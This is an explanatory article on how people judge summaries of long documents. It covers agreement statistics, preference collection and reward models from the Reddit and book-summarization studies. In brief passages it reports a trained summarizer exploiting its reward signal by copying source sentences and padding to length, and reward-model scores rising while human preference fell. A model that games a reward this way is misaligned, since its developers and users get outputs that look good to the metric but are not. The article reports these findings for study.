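# How people judge summaries of long documents and other long model outputs

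## What judging a long summary involves

In human evaluation of summaries, people judge how well a short text represents a longer one. Researchers in natural language processing use these judgments to compare summarization systems and to train language models on what readers prefer. A summary of a news article is quick to judge, but for a book, a court record or a long scientific paper, the judge first has to learn what the document contains, which can take hours.

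People who judge outputs for a study are usually called annotators, though some papers call them "labelers". An annotator might have to pick the better of two 300-word summaries of a 100,000-word novel (the source text) without having read the novel. The first summary reads smoothly and follows a governess from her arrival at a country house to her marriage. The second is clumsier, but it mentions that the governess has been living under a dead woman's name.

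Asking which summary is "better" combines several questions. Coherence is whether a summary makes sense to someone who hasn't read the source text. An annotator can judge this in a few minutes from the summary alone, and the first summary is more coherent. Faithfulness is whether the source text supports everything in the summary. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition of an error as any statement that contradicts the source or is not stated, entailed or strongly implied by it. The dead woman's name could be central to the plot or invented by the model, and the annotator can't tell which from the 300 words alone. Coverage is whether the summary includes what matters most in the source text and leaves out the trivial. If the false name is in the book, the first summary has left out the book's main secret.

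Judging either faithfulness or coverage requires the source text. If a summary of a novel says that the governess has a false name, an annotator can confirm the claim by finding one passage that supports it. To establish that the summary made the claim up, she has to check the whole book. Judging coverage requires even more, because she has to know the whole novel and decide which events matter most to the story.

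An omission is the hardest fault to see because nothing in the summary marks it. A reader can look up an invented name, but a summary that leaves out a death reads like the summary of a novel in which nobody dies. Comparing two summaries helps a little, since a false name in one suggests a possible gap in the other, but it doesn't help if both leave out the same death.

Researchers' instructions do not always separate accuracy from coverage. In *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024), master's students rated summaries of legal text separately for accuracy and coverage, but the paper defines accuracy as whether the summary "contains the same information as the source document". Read literally, this definition makes every omission an inaccuracy, so a summary that leaves something out loses points on both ratings.

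In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI experiment in training models on human choices, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to make a single overall judgment by picking the best of four summaries. They told annotators that a good summary accurately states the important points and makes sense on its own. Often all four had some defect, so each annotator had to decide alone whether a small error was worse than a missing point. Ziegler and colleagues found this hard to do consistently even when they did the labeling themselves. They suggested asking people to describe a summary's problems or propose a correction, since two people who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that both problems are real.

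### Formats for collecting a judgment

In a pairwise preference, the annotator sees two outputs and picks the better one, though some studies allow ties. The format suits people who can tell that one summary is better but can't give it a score. Ziegler and colleagues began with ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped them because two good annotators would often rank the samples the same way and still score them differently. The scores also drifted during training, as the model changed and annotators adjusted to its new outputs. Choosing among four options also let annotators compare more outputs for each source text they read.

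A preference, however, doesn't show how much better the annotator thought one summary was, or why. The annotator who picks the smooth summary of the novel may have valued the prose, or may have thought that the false name sounded made up, and the data are the same either way. One summary also wins even when both are bad. And a choice can depend on something the researchers didn't mean to measure, such as length. In *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025), five doctoral students compared summaries of research papers and remarked that one system's were much longer than the others. They averaged 2,084 words, compared with 1,450 and 982 for the rival systems. The researchers then added a version cut to an average of 1,573 words to make the comparison fairer.

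The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of systems, with ten systems making 45 pairs for every document. Best-worst scaling takes less work because the annotator looks at a set of summaries and names only the best and the worst.

A Likert rating is a score on a fixed scale, commonly 1 to 5, that an annotator gives to one output by itself. Studies usually collect a separate rating for each quality, so the first summary of the novel might get 5 for coherence and 2 for coverage. Unlike a preference, ratings can show that both summaries are poor. *CADS* (2024), a review of research on summarizing dialogue, points out that ratings do not show where the problems in a summary are. A 2 for faithfulness may mean one serious error or six small ones. Ratings also do not show whether the annotator was able to judge the summary, since somebody who has not read the novel can still enter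 a 4 for coverage.

Claim-level judgment breaks the summary up. The annotator takes one clause, sentence or extracted statement at a time and decides whether the source text supports it. The researchers then average the answers. As Krishna and colleagues write it,

F(summary) = (1/n) × (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)

where n is the number of claims and each F is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one. If 18 of 20 claims hold up, the summary scores 0.9, and anyone can see which two failed. The average gives every claim equal weight, so a mistake about who the governess is costs no more than a mistake about the colour of her coat. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a consistent notion of importance is hard to establish across subjects and readers. A more serious gap is that the annotator goes only through the claims that are there. A summary made of a single true sentence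 scores 1.0.

Annotators can catch omissions only if the list of claims they check comes from somewhere other than the summary being judged. In the Pyramid method, one of the standard formats that *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) describes, researchers extract units of content from a reference summary, and annotators check which of those units the new summary contains. The writer of the reference, rather than the annotator, reads the source and decides what matters in it. *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025) reports a similar shortcut, in which one expert used best-worst scaling to compare four systems' summaries on 62 examples, judging their content against reference summaries. These judgments can be no better than the reference. If its writer left out the false name as unimportant, a new summary is not marked down for omitting it too.

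Some studies ask judges for many kinds of assessment at once, which takes a long time. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten doctors evaluated 200 summaries. They gave separate scores for correctness, completeness, conciseness and usefulness, stated their preferences and wrote down their reasons. They also marked 1,800 concepts. Although the doctors already knew the field, the work took more than 120 hours, an average of at least 36 minutes per summary.

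### Agreement and accuracy

No answer key exists for "better", so researchers check judgments against one another. Inter-annotator agreement is how often, or how closely, different annotators give the same judgment on the same item. The plain percentage is too flattering, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. The usual correction for two annotators choosing among fixed categories is Cohen's kappa, for which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula

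κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. A negative value means the annotators agree less often than they would by chance.

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs of summaries and agree on 70, and each picks summary A half the time. If they chose at random at those rates, they would both pick A on a quarter of the pairs and both pick B on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. By one common convention, values from 0.2 to 0.4 are "fair", although James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators. Krippendorff's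 alpha, a related measure, also handles missing judgments and can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if one of the answers is rare, as unsupported claims are in a good summary. Suppose two annotators each flag 5 claims out of 100 but never the same one. They agree on 90 of the 100, but chance agreement at those rates is 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. The low kappa is informative here because the annotators have no flags in common, which the 90% agreement doesn't show. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), a project that labeled test questions by the kind of reasoning they require, the two annotators agreed 98.99% of the time on one rare label, with a kappa of nearly zero. A reader needs both figures, and preferably the number of flags as well.

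Even a high kappa would not establish that the annotators were right. If every pair does have a correct answer, and two annotators are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 70% agreement could therefore come from two fairly good judges, with p about 0.82, or from two very bad ones, with p about 0.18.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Two annotators who have not read the novel may both choose the smoother summary every time. Their kappa would be 1, but they would be wrong whenever the smoother summary was the false one. James likewise distinguishes reliability, the consistency of the judgments, from validity, whether they measure the intended thing. He adds that tight deadlines lead people to make superficial judgments, which may raise agreement.

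When Ziegler and colleagues had annotators choose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, two annotators made the same choice 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An annotator and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time, and two researchers 61%. The annotators therefore agreed somewhat more with one another than with the researchers. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were mainly checking whether a summary copied its sentences from the source, which is quick to do. The difference is modest given the margins of error (2 points on the 46% and 5 on the 38%), and it was reversed in another task, choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story.

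Judgments can be used to assess a single summary, which gives an instance-level result, or averaged over many outputs to assess the system that wrote them, which gives a system-level result. A system-level result can be reliable even when the individual judgments are not. Suppose system A writes the better summary for 70 novels in 100, and annotators identify the better summary 65% of the time. A will then win 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 56% of the comparisons. Over 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so A's lead is clear, though much smaller than its true lead. Over 50 comparisons, the standard error is about 7 points, and B could well come out ahead.

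*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) measured how reliably annotators judged short news summaries and the systems that wrote them. With Likert ratings on XSum, a dataset of summaries about one sentence long, Krippendorff's alpha for individual summaries was only 0.22. Split-half reliability, which compares the system results from two halves of the annotations, was 0.93. On CNN/DM, another news dataset, Likert ratings did poorly on both measures, with 0.04 and 0.46, while best-worst scaling reached 0.16 and 0.88. Averaging noisy judgments can therefore produce reliable system comparisons, but not always, and it only reduces errors that fall in different directions. If annotators share a preference for longer summaries, collecting more comparisons won't remove that bias.

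### How often researchers ask people

Krishna and colleagues reviewed 162 papers from June 2018 to September 2022 that tested systems on long-form summarization datasets, which they defined as those whose summaries average at least 150 words. Of these papers, 101 had no human evaluation and another 17 had people judge only short summaries, so 73% had no human evaluation of long summaries.

Of the 44 papers that had people judge long summaries, 37 asked for a judgment of the whole summary, 24 by Likert rating and 13 by comparing two outputs. Six had people judge smaller units such as sentences. Most papers covered fewer than 50 summaries. Although 33 used more than one annotator per summary, only 12 reported agreement and 2 released the raw judgments. For most of these papers, readers therefore can't see how consistent the judgments were or calculate it themselves. The reasons are practical,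 as 20 papers described such evaluation as slow, difficult or expensive, and 13 mentioned that it needed experts. Because there was no common method, Krishna and colleagues ran their own tests comparing whole-summary ratings with clause-by-clause checking.

Those figures describe practice up to 2022. For a later and broader count, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort the papers of the main computational linguistics conferences from 2023 to 2025, in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. They identified 3,620 papers on long-form generation of every kind, including dialogue and stories. Of these, 1,891 (52%) had some human evaluation, with shares of 61% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The shares are approximate, because 72 of the 356 papers that people then checked did not belong in the set.

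Of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues coded by hand, 46% reported agreement between annotators. Among papers with more than one annotator, 51% did, compared with 12 of 33 (36%) in the earlier survey. This may be progress, but only 26 of the 284 papers were about summarization, and the largest group dealt with dialogue, where the annotator rarely has to understand a long document first. Half of the 284 also used model judges, which are language models that score or compare outputs in place of a person.

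*A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) found that only 20% of studies included human evaluation, and only 9% of these used experts.

In recent papers, researchers often make the judging manageable by choosing easier material. *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) presents a method for long documents, but its human evaluation used QMSum, the dataset with relatively short summaries, to hold down cost. Forty crowdworkers, paid $17 an hour, rated 20 summaries. *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* used 20 papers on natural language processing and recruited judges who had published in that field, because asking judges to read long documents from an unfamiliar field seemed impractical. This is a sensible way to get informed judgments of research papers, but it doesn't help with a novel that none of the annotators has read.

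## Choosing between summaries of Reddit posts

Researchers at OpenAI used texts that an annotator can read in a minute or two to develop much of their method for collecting preferences between summaries. Most of the texts came from Reddit, a discussion site where people who write long posts often add a short summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The posts are a useful baseline for longer documents because annotators could check each summary against the whole post, so their disagreements rarely came from being unable to get through the text.

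Ziegler and colleagues had found it hard to weigh one summary's defect against another's. They trained a summarizer on about 60,000 judgments of which of four summaries was best. Annotators then preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the ones the posts' own writers had supplied 96% of the time. This worried the researchers because their model had learned to copy whole sentences from the post, which it did 71% of the time. Annotators even slightly preferred the post's first three sentences to the trained model's summary, by 55% to 45%.

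Copying keeps a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the trained model's summaries and found 26 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate the human-written ones. They had told annotators to mark down invented information and had said nothing against copying, so the annotators were partly following instructions. The researchers noticed the problem late because annotators worked while the model was training. By the time the labeling company spotted a careless worker, some of that worker's choices had already been used to train the model. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that averaging more votes would solve all these problems, and preferred less ambiguous tasks.

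### Preparing the annotators

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the ambiguous task and focused on the annotators. They used posts of up to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words, since a token is a word or a piece of one) and summaries of up to 48 tokens. Nearly two-thirds of the posts asked for or discussed advice about relationships and dating. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who will read only the summary.

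The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few annotators, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through a paid training round. For some pairs, they saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

For each comparison, an annotator read the summaries and wrote down what she took each one to mean before she saw the post. The order matters because someone who already knows the story fills in the gaps in a vague summary without noticing. In one post from the dataset, a 20-year-old who once had a girlfriend for three years is about to go on his first ever date, with a girl he met at a festival. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship". Someone who has read the post knows what he means,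 but anyone else could think that he and his partner have been together for three years and are only now going on a date.

After reading the post, annotators used a 9-point scale to mark which of two summaries was better and how confident they were. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Annotators had to learn how to weigh these against each other through practice and feedback, because the instructions gave no fixed rule.

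Stiennon and colleagues paid annotators by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show people where they had differed. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. To check whether standards were drifting, they repeatedly inserted comparisons of the same two kinds of summary, and the preference between them mostly stayed the same. Annotators spent thousands of hours on the training set.

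Some pairs were still hard to judge. One post is by a bride who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. She worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law and is also having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A mentions both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try dresses on. Summary B is accurate but mentions only the fear of crying and giving offence. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this example to show a conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it is harder than most.

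### Turning choices into scores

A reward model turns such choices into a score for each summary. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two summaries of the same post, the model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make people's choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_other). It is 0.31 if the model gave the preferred summary a 0.73 chance, and 1.31 if it gave that chance to the other. The formula uses the annotator's choice but not their confidence in it.

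When people are split almost evenly between two summaries, the summaries get similar scores. For the two wedding summaries, A won by four votes to three, and the gap that best fits this split is log(4/3), or 0.29. From the scores, a reader could tell that people slightly preferred A, but not that A contains a false claim and B leaves out most of the story.

Stiennon and colleagues then trained a summarizer to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. A little of this training produced summaries that annotators liked better. When they optimized much harder against an earlier reward model, its scores kept rising, but annotators eventually liked the summaries less.

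### The preference for longer summaries

The trained summarizer also learned to write close to the 48-token limit, because annotators tended to prefer longer summaries within it. Length therefore confounds the comparison, since people who choose its summaries may be responding to better writing or just to more words.

To separate the two, the researchers fitted a regression to the annotators' choices. It can be written as

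log-odds(A preferred) = a_A − a_B + b × log(length of A / length of B)

where a_A and a_B stand for the systems that wrote the summaries and b for the pull of length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and leaves an estimate of how the systems would compare without it. With this correction, the share of comparisons that the larger trained model won against human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size that had learned only by imitation.

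The correction can't show whether the annotators were wrong to prefer the longer summaries. A summary this short may need ten more words to mention the bridal party. On separate 7-point ratings, the trained model improved most in coverage, which extra words can increase. Stiennon and colleagues accept that a longer or a shorter summary might be better depending on how much one values brevity. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later project on book summaries, researchers tried to address the problem by instructing annotators to judge how well each summary used a "budget" equal to its own length.

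The researchers used news articles to check whether annotators had good reasons for their ratings. Annotators gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7, and the human-written highlights only 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and the researchers estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at equal length, so length accounts for most of the difference. The researchers then examined 143 cases, including 20 in which annotators had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the highlights. Of those 20 sets of highlights, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The low ratings were reasonable, which the researchers could confirm because the articles were short enough to reread.

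The reward model favoured length more strongly than people did. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators improve summaries with small edits, then asked other people to compare the two versions without knowing which had been edited. The second group preferred the improved version 89% of the time when the edit had made it longer and 76% when it had made it shorter. The figures for the larger reward model were 89% and 66%. The longer edits may have been better, but that wouldn't explain why the model did worse than people on the shorter ones.

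Later work has found the same tendency outside summarization. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which annotators tended to pick the longer response. It also cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the lengths in the training data weakened the link between length and reward but made predictions of people's preferences less accurate overall. People sometimes have a good reason to prefer the longer answer, and a blanket correction for length removes those preferences too.

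### How often people agreed

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on comparisons where neither person was indifferent, so guessing would give 50%.

| Who made the choices | Agreement |
|---|---|
| An annotator and a researcher | about 65% to 85%, depending on the annotator and the pair |
| Two researchers | about 65% to 80%, depending on the pair |
| Two researchers who had discussed the pair | about 95% |
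| Two annotators, on the training comparisons | 72% |
| One annotator and a researcher, on comparisons with several votes | 72% |
| The majority of three annotators and a researcher, on the same comparisons | 77% |

On the set of pairs that researchers had judged most often, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margins of error. If people chose each side equally often, correcting these rates for chance, as kappa does, gives about 0.54 and 0.46. The same rough calculation for Ziegler and colleagues' best-of-four choices gives 0.17 between an annotator and a researcher and 0.48 between two researchers. Choosing from four is a different task, so small differences between the two sets of figures mean little. Still, annotators seem to have agreed with researchers much more than before, while researchers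 agreed with one another about as much.

Part of that improvement came from selecting annotators whose judgments matched the researchers'. The remaining disagreement doesn't seem to come from a few careless people, because leaving out the annotators with the lowest agreement did not improve the reward model. The 95% agreement after discussion suggests that people could settle many of the disputed pairs by pointing out something the other had missed, though in some cases one researcher may have given way.

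Combining votes helped less than one might expect. Suppose three annotators each choose the right summary 72% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81

Stiennon and colleagues found that a single annotator agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators agreed 77% of the time. These rates measure accuracy only roughly, because the researcher can also be wrong. If annotators and researchers all err independently, the researchers' 73% agreement with one another implies that each is right about 84% of the time. An annotator who agrees with them 72% of the time is then right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three about 92%. That majority would agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the measured 77%. However, the 73% comes from a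 different set of pairs, so the match could be a coincidence.

The annotators' mistakes probably aren't independent either, since some pairs are hard for everybody and people can share a preference. On pairs written by the larger trained model, individual annotators chose the longer summary 56% of the time, but the combined vote of a group favored it 80% of the time, with a standard error of 9 points. The group figures for two other sets of pairs were only 61% and 55%, which is a reason to be cautious about the 80%. If annotators do share a preference for longer summaries, combining their votes made its effect stronger.

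Collecting three votes per pair also takes three times as long, so Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one and used the time to compare more pairs. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points.

### Closely matched pairs

Agreement was lowest when both summaries came from the same trained model. Two annotators agreed on 60% of pairs written by the larger trained model (with a standard error of 6 points), compared with 71% of pairs from the model of the same size that had learned by imitation. This is a problem for improving a summarizer further, because people then have to compare its own outputs.

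*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the sigmoid formula holds for such pairs. An older idea in choice theory is that people compare two near-copies only on the few details that differ, which can make their choices more one-sided than the overall scores predict. The paper allowed for this with a multiplier k, making the probability sigmoid(k × (r_A − r_B)). On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, k was 1.37 for pairs of versions of the same model, relative to pairs of unrelated models.

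Bakshi and colleagues reanalysed 177,467 of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released, including those collected for evaluation. For two summaries from the same model, k was 1.17, which raises a predicted 65% preference to 67%. In the training comparisons alone, k was only 1.02. Annotators were also less confident about same-model pairs than the estimated gap in quality would predict, which does not fit well with the idea that near-copies are easier to tell apart. They call the result inconclusive. Although there is plenty of evidence that people disagree about close pairs of summaries, there is no good evidence that these pairs need a different formula.

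### What to expect from longer documents

Pairs of annotators in this project disagreed on 28% of the training comparisons, even though the posts were at most about 400 words long, the summaries were only a sentence or two, and the annotators had paid training and could ask researchers questions. If annotators agree 70% of the time about summaries of a novel, or experts do about long research reports, the length of the text isn't necessarily the reason. Length does make disagreements harder to settle, because two researchers who disagree about a Reddit post can both reread it in a couple of minutes and discuss it, but they can't reread a novel that quickly.

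## Comparing book summaries piece by piece

Several of the researchers who had collected preferences between summaries of Reddit posts later worked on novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole books, using judgments from people who had not read them. Their system cuts a book into short passages, summarizes each one, and then summarizes the summaries until only one remains. This procedure is now called hierarchical merging. At each step, an annotator can compare two short summaries of a short text, much as with Reddit posts.

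Wu and colleagues used books as a test case for the wider problem of training a model to do work that takes people too long to check. They chose mostly narrative fiction because they thought it would be the hardest kind of book to summarize.

### How the system splits a book

If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it directly. If it is too long, a program cuts it into pieces of similar length, preferably at paragraph or chapter breaks, and applies the same rule to each piece. The program then joins the summaries in order, and the model summarizes the result. A typical book takes four rounds.

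| Round | What the model summarizes | Number per book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a passage of about 600 tokens from the book | about 200 | 128 tokens |
| 2 | 10 to 13 summaries from round 1 | about 20 | 192 tokens |
| 3 | up to 8 summaries from round 2 | about 3 (estimated from the other figures) | 384 tokens |
| 4 | the summaries from round 3 | 1 | 384 tokens |

Two hundred passages of 600 tokens make 120,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words, so even the longest final summary is about 1/300 the length of the book.

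A passage from the middle of a novel often makes little sense on its own, because it mentions people and events from earlier in the book. The researchers therefore also gave the model its earlier summaries from the same round. For pages 5 and 6, for instance, the model received the text of those pages and the latest of its summaries of pages 1 to 4.

This context didn't reach back very far, because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A 600-token passage and space for a 128-token summary leave about 1,300 tokens, enough for ten full-length earlier summaries, or more if they are shorter. The program dropped the oldest ones first. If the governess in the invented novel arrives at the house in passage 3, her arrival is no longer in the context by passage 150. The second round has even less room for context, because its 10 to 13 summaries can fill 1,280 to 1,664 tokens, which leaves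 space for only one to three earlier merges.

A summary's content also depends partly on where the book is cut. To produce several summaries of one book, the researchers moved the cuts at random, and the summaries differed noticeably.

### What the annotators compared

Annotators judged one node at a time. They read the node's input and chose the better of two summaries the model had generated from it. In the first round the input was a passage from the book, and in every later round it was a group of the model's own summaries from the previous round, to be merged. The researchers told annotators to judge a summary only against this input, even when the summary covered fifty pages of the novel.

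After the first round, then, annotators judge accuracy and coverage against the earlier summaries, not the book. Suppose the housekeeper in the governess novel burns a letter, but the model's summary of that passage says the governess burns it. In the next round, an annotator compares summary A, which repeats the mistake, with summary B, which names the housekeeper by a lucky guess. Under the instructions, A is accurate and B is not, even though B is right about the novel. Similarly, if none of the first-round summaries mentions the governess's false name, annotators have no grounds for marking down a later summary that omits it.

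The instructions gave three main criteria: coverage, accuracy (faithfulness to the input) and coherence. A fourth criterion, abstraction, mattered mostly in the later rounds. It favoured summaries that described larger developments in the story over those that listed events, and annotators could decide how much weight to give it. The instructions also included smaller rules: a summary should follow on from the ones before it, make clear who each pronoun refers to, and mark uncertainty in square brackets, as in "[maybe]".

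Annotators had often preferred the longer of two Reddit summaries. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to judge each summary by how well it used its own length. If A has 100 tokens and B has 200, the annotator imagines A had a "budget" of 100 tokens and B a budget of 200, and picks the one that used its budget better. A 100-token summary can therefore beat a 200-token summary that covers the same events with padding, or even one that contains more useful information but wastes more of its space.

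The researchers report that length had no significant effect on summary quality in this project, so they saw no need for the statistical correction that Stiennon and colleagues had used. However, the rule makes the annotator's job more demanding. To judge how well a summary uses 200 tokens, she needs some idea of what a very good summary of that length would contain. She can form one after reading a 450-word passage, but doing so for a whole novel would be much harder. The rule also doesn't account for whether the extra information in a longer summary is worth the extra time, which matters to someone choosing a summary to read.

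Besides choosing between summaries, annotators rated each one from 1 to 7 on the four criteria and overall. For merges, they also rated how coherent the input was. They agreed less about the summaries when they found the input less coherent. The quality of the input tended to fall from round to round, so agreement was probably weakest near the top, where one judgment covers the largest part of the book.

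Noisy judgments may help explain why a model trained only on the opening of each book (the first 10 to 13 passages and the merge that joins them) did about as well on whole books as a model trained on judgments from every round. Wu and colleagues list noise among several possible causes of this disappointing result, along with too little tuning and a poor mix of tasks during training. Their last model, which had the most data, was worse than the one before it. They couldn't explain why and didn't rule out a bug, so this result is weak evidence about the judgments.

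### What a judgment costs

The researchers timed the work on first-round passages. Reading took about 2.5 minutes, each comparison another 1.5 minutes, and writing a summary from scratch 4 minutes. A single comparison therefore costs 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 minutes. If the annotator makes three comparisons after one reading, the cost of each is

(2.5 + 3 × 1.5) / 3 ≈ 2.3 minutes

In practice it was about 1.8 minutes. One likely reason is that the three comparisons usually used pairs from the same three summaries, so annotators could reuse their understanding of a summary from one comparison in the next.

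This arrangement saves time, but the third answer may add no information. A consistent annotator who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Three summaries can be ranked in only six orders, while three unrelated comparisons have eight possible outcomes, so the three linked answers carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of information instead of 3, or about 14% less. The measured time per comparison was more than 20% below the calculated 2.3 minutes, so the arrangement still yielded more information per minute.

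Annotators took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book, and over an hour more to write a summary. The researchers estimate that this is more than 50 times as long as a single task on one piece. That ratio fits tasks of up to about 15 minutes, the upper end of what they report for writing one summary or making a set of three comparisons. Reading the book takes 180 times as long as making a single 4-minute comparison. In the time needed to judge and write 100,000 summaries of pieces, annotators could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

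The 12 hours look plausible given research on reading speed. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at an average of 260 words a minute, with most people between 200 and 320. At 260 words a minute, a novel of 100,000 words takes about six and a half hours, and 12 hours is enough for 187,000 words. The annotators were probably slower, since people who know they will have to judge a summary may well read more carefully than people reading for pleasure. A passage of 600 tokens has about 450 words, so 2.5 minutes per passage works out at 180 words a minute, although they may have spent some of that time reading the earlier summaries. At that pace, 12 hours would cover about 130,000 words.

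Splitting a book into passages saves time only if annotators skip most of them. Doing one comparison for each of the 200 passages, at 4 minutes each, would take 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours, which is slightly longer than reading the book. This project saved time by sampling nodes, which is enough for training a reward model because the researchers needed many judgments on varied material. But sampling doesn't show whether the final summary of a given novel is good, so Wu and colleagues had to pay people to read whole books to find that out.

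### The verdict of people who had read the book

They used the 40 most popular books from 2020 on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. All were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two annotators read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's on the 1-to-7 scale. This kind of evaluation takes less time per summary when each annotator rates more summaries. If someone reads for 12 hours and then rates 15 summaries, the reading comes to 48 minutes per summary.

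The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model-written summaries were better, compared with 72% for annotators judging Reddit summaries. If each side of a comparison wins equally often, 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Some of the differences in quality were probably obvious, because the researchers were testing a large model and a much smaller one, each trained in several ways. Each reader had also written a summary of the book, and so had already thought about what belonged in one. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that summaries of books are easier to judge.

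The best model received a 6 for over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. On average, the model's summaries were well below that standard. When all 40 books are ranked from highest to lowest by the average rating of their model-written summaries, the six non-fiction books come 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th.

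A model's summary of *In an Instant*, a novel by Suzanne Redfearn, received an overall rating of 2. According to a human-written summary, a car crash kills a girl named Finn, who then watches over her family as a ghost. Her brother Oz later dies in the cold. In the model's summary, the crash kills someone named Mo, Finn does not appear, and Oz is the brother of Vance, who is really the boyfriend of Finn's sister. Readers gave the model's summary 1.5 for accuracy but 3 for coherence. Someone who hadn't read the novel might have wondered why Mo appears at a wedding after her death, but would have had no reason to doubt that Oz and Vance were brothers.

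Mistakes about characters topped the list of problems that annotators reported. The model often attributed actions to the wrong character or got relationships wrong, and it sometimes gave the protagonist a minor character's name or even the author's. Summaries that missed the point of the book came next. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. The model also favoured material from early in the book and had difficulty with flashbacks.

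Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries at any of the separate steps. Wu and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the final summary contains the errors of every round. People who know the book may also be stricter because they can see what is missing. Both explanations mean that the scores for the separate steps made the system look better than it was.

### What goes missing between rounds

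A small calculation shows how good steps can add up to a poor summary. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the model keeps 80% of the important information in its input at each of the four rounds. The share that reaches the final summary is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Each annotator sees a summary that keeps four-fifths of what mattered in its input, but the losses compound over successive rounds, so the final summary keeps only about two-fifths of what mattered in the book. False statements also accumulate, because later summaries are based on earlier ones as if those were accurate.

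The calculation assumes that a good enough model could keep everything important. Sometimes it couldn't, because the passage doesn't contain the information needed to interpret it. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance. The model had only the passage and some earlier summaries, and it wrote that he was proposing marriage. An annotator with the same limited material could easily make the same mistake or accept the summary as reasonable. In later rounds, a merged summary that mentions the proposal agrees with its input, so it counts as accurate. An annotator who knew the novel or had read the chapter would notice the error at once.

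Other details matter only because of what happens later, as with a clue in a mystery. Suppose that in passage 12 the governess unpacks a trunk marked with another woman's initials, and nobody in the scene remarks on it. A first-round summary that mentions the initials seems to waste space, and the instructions told annotators to penalize small details that seemed unimportant. A careful annotator will therefore prefer a summary that leaves them out, and the clue will be missing when the novel reveals the false name in passage 170. A better annotator would have made the same choice, given what she was allowed to read.

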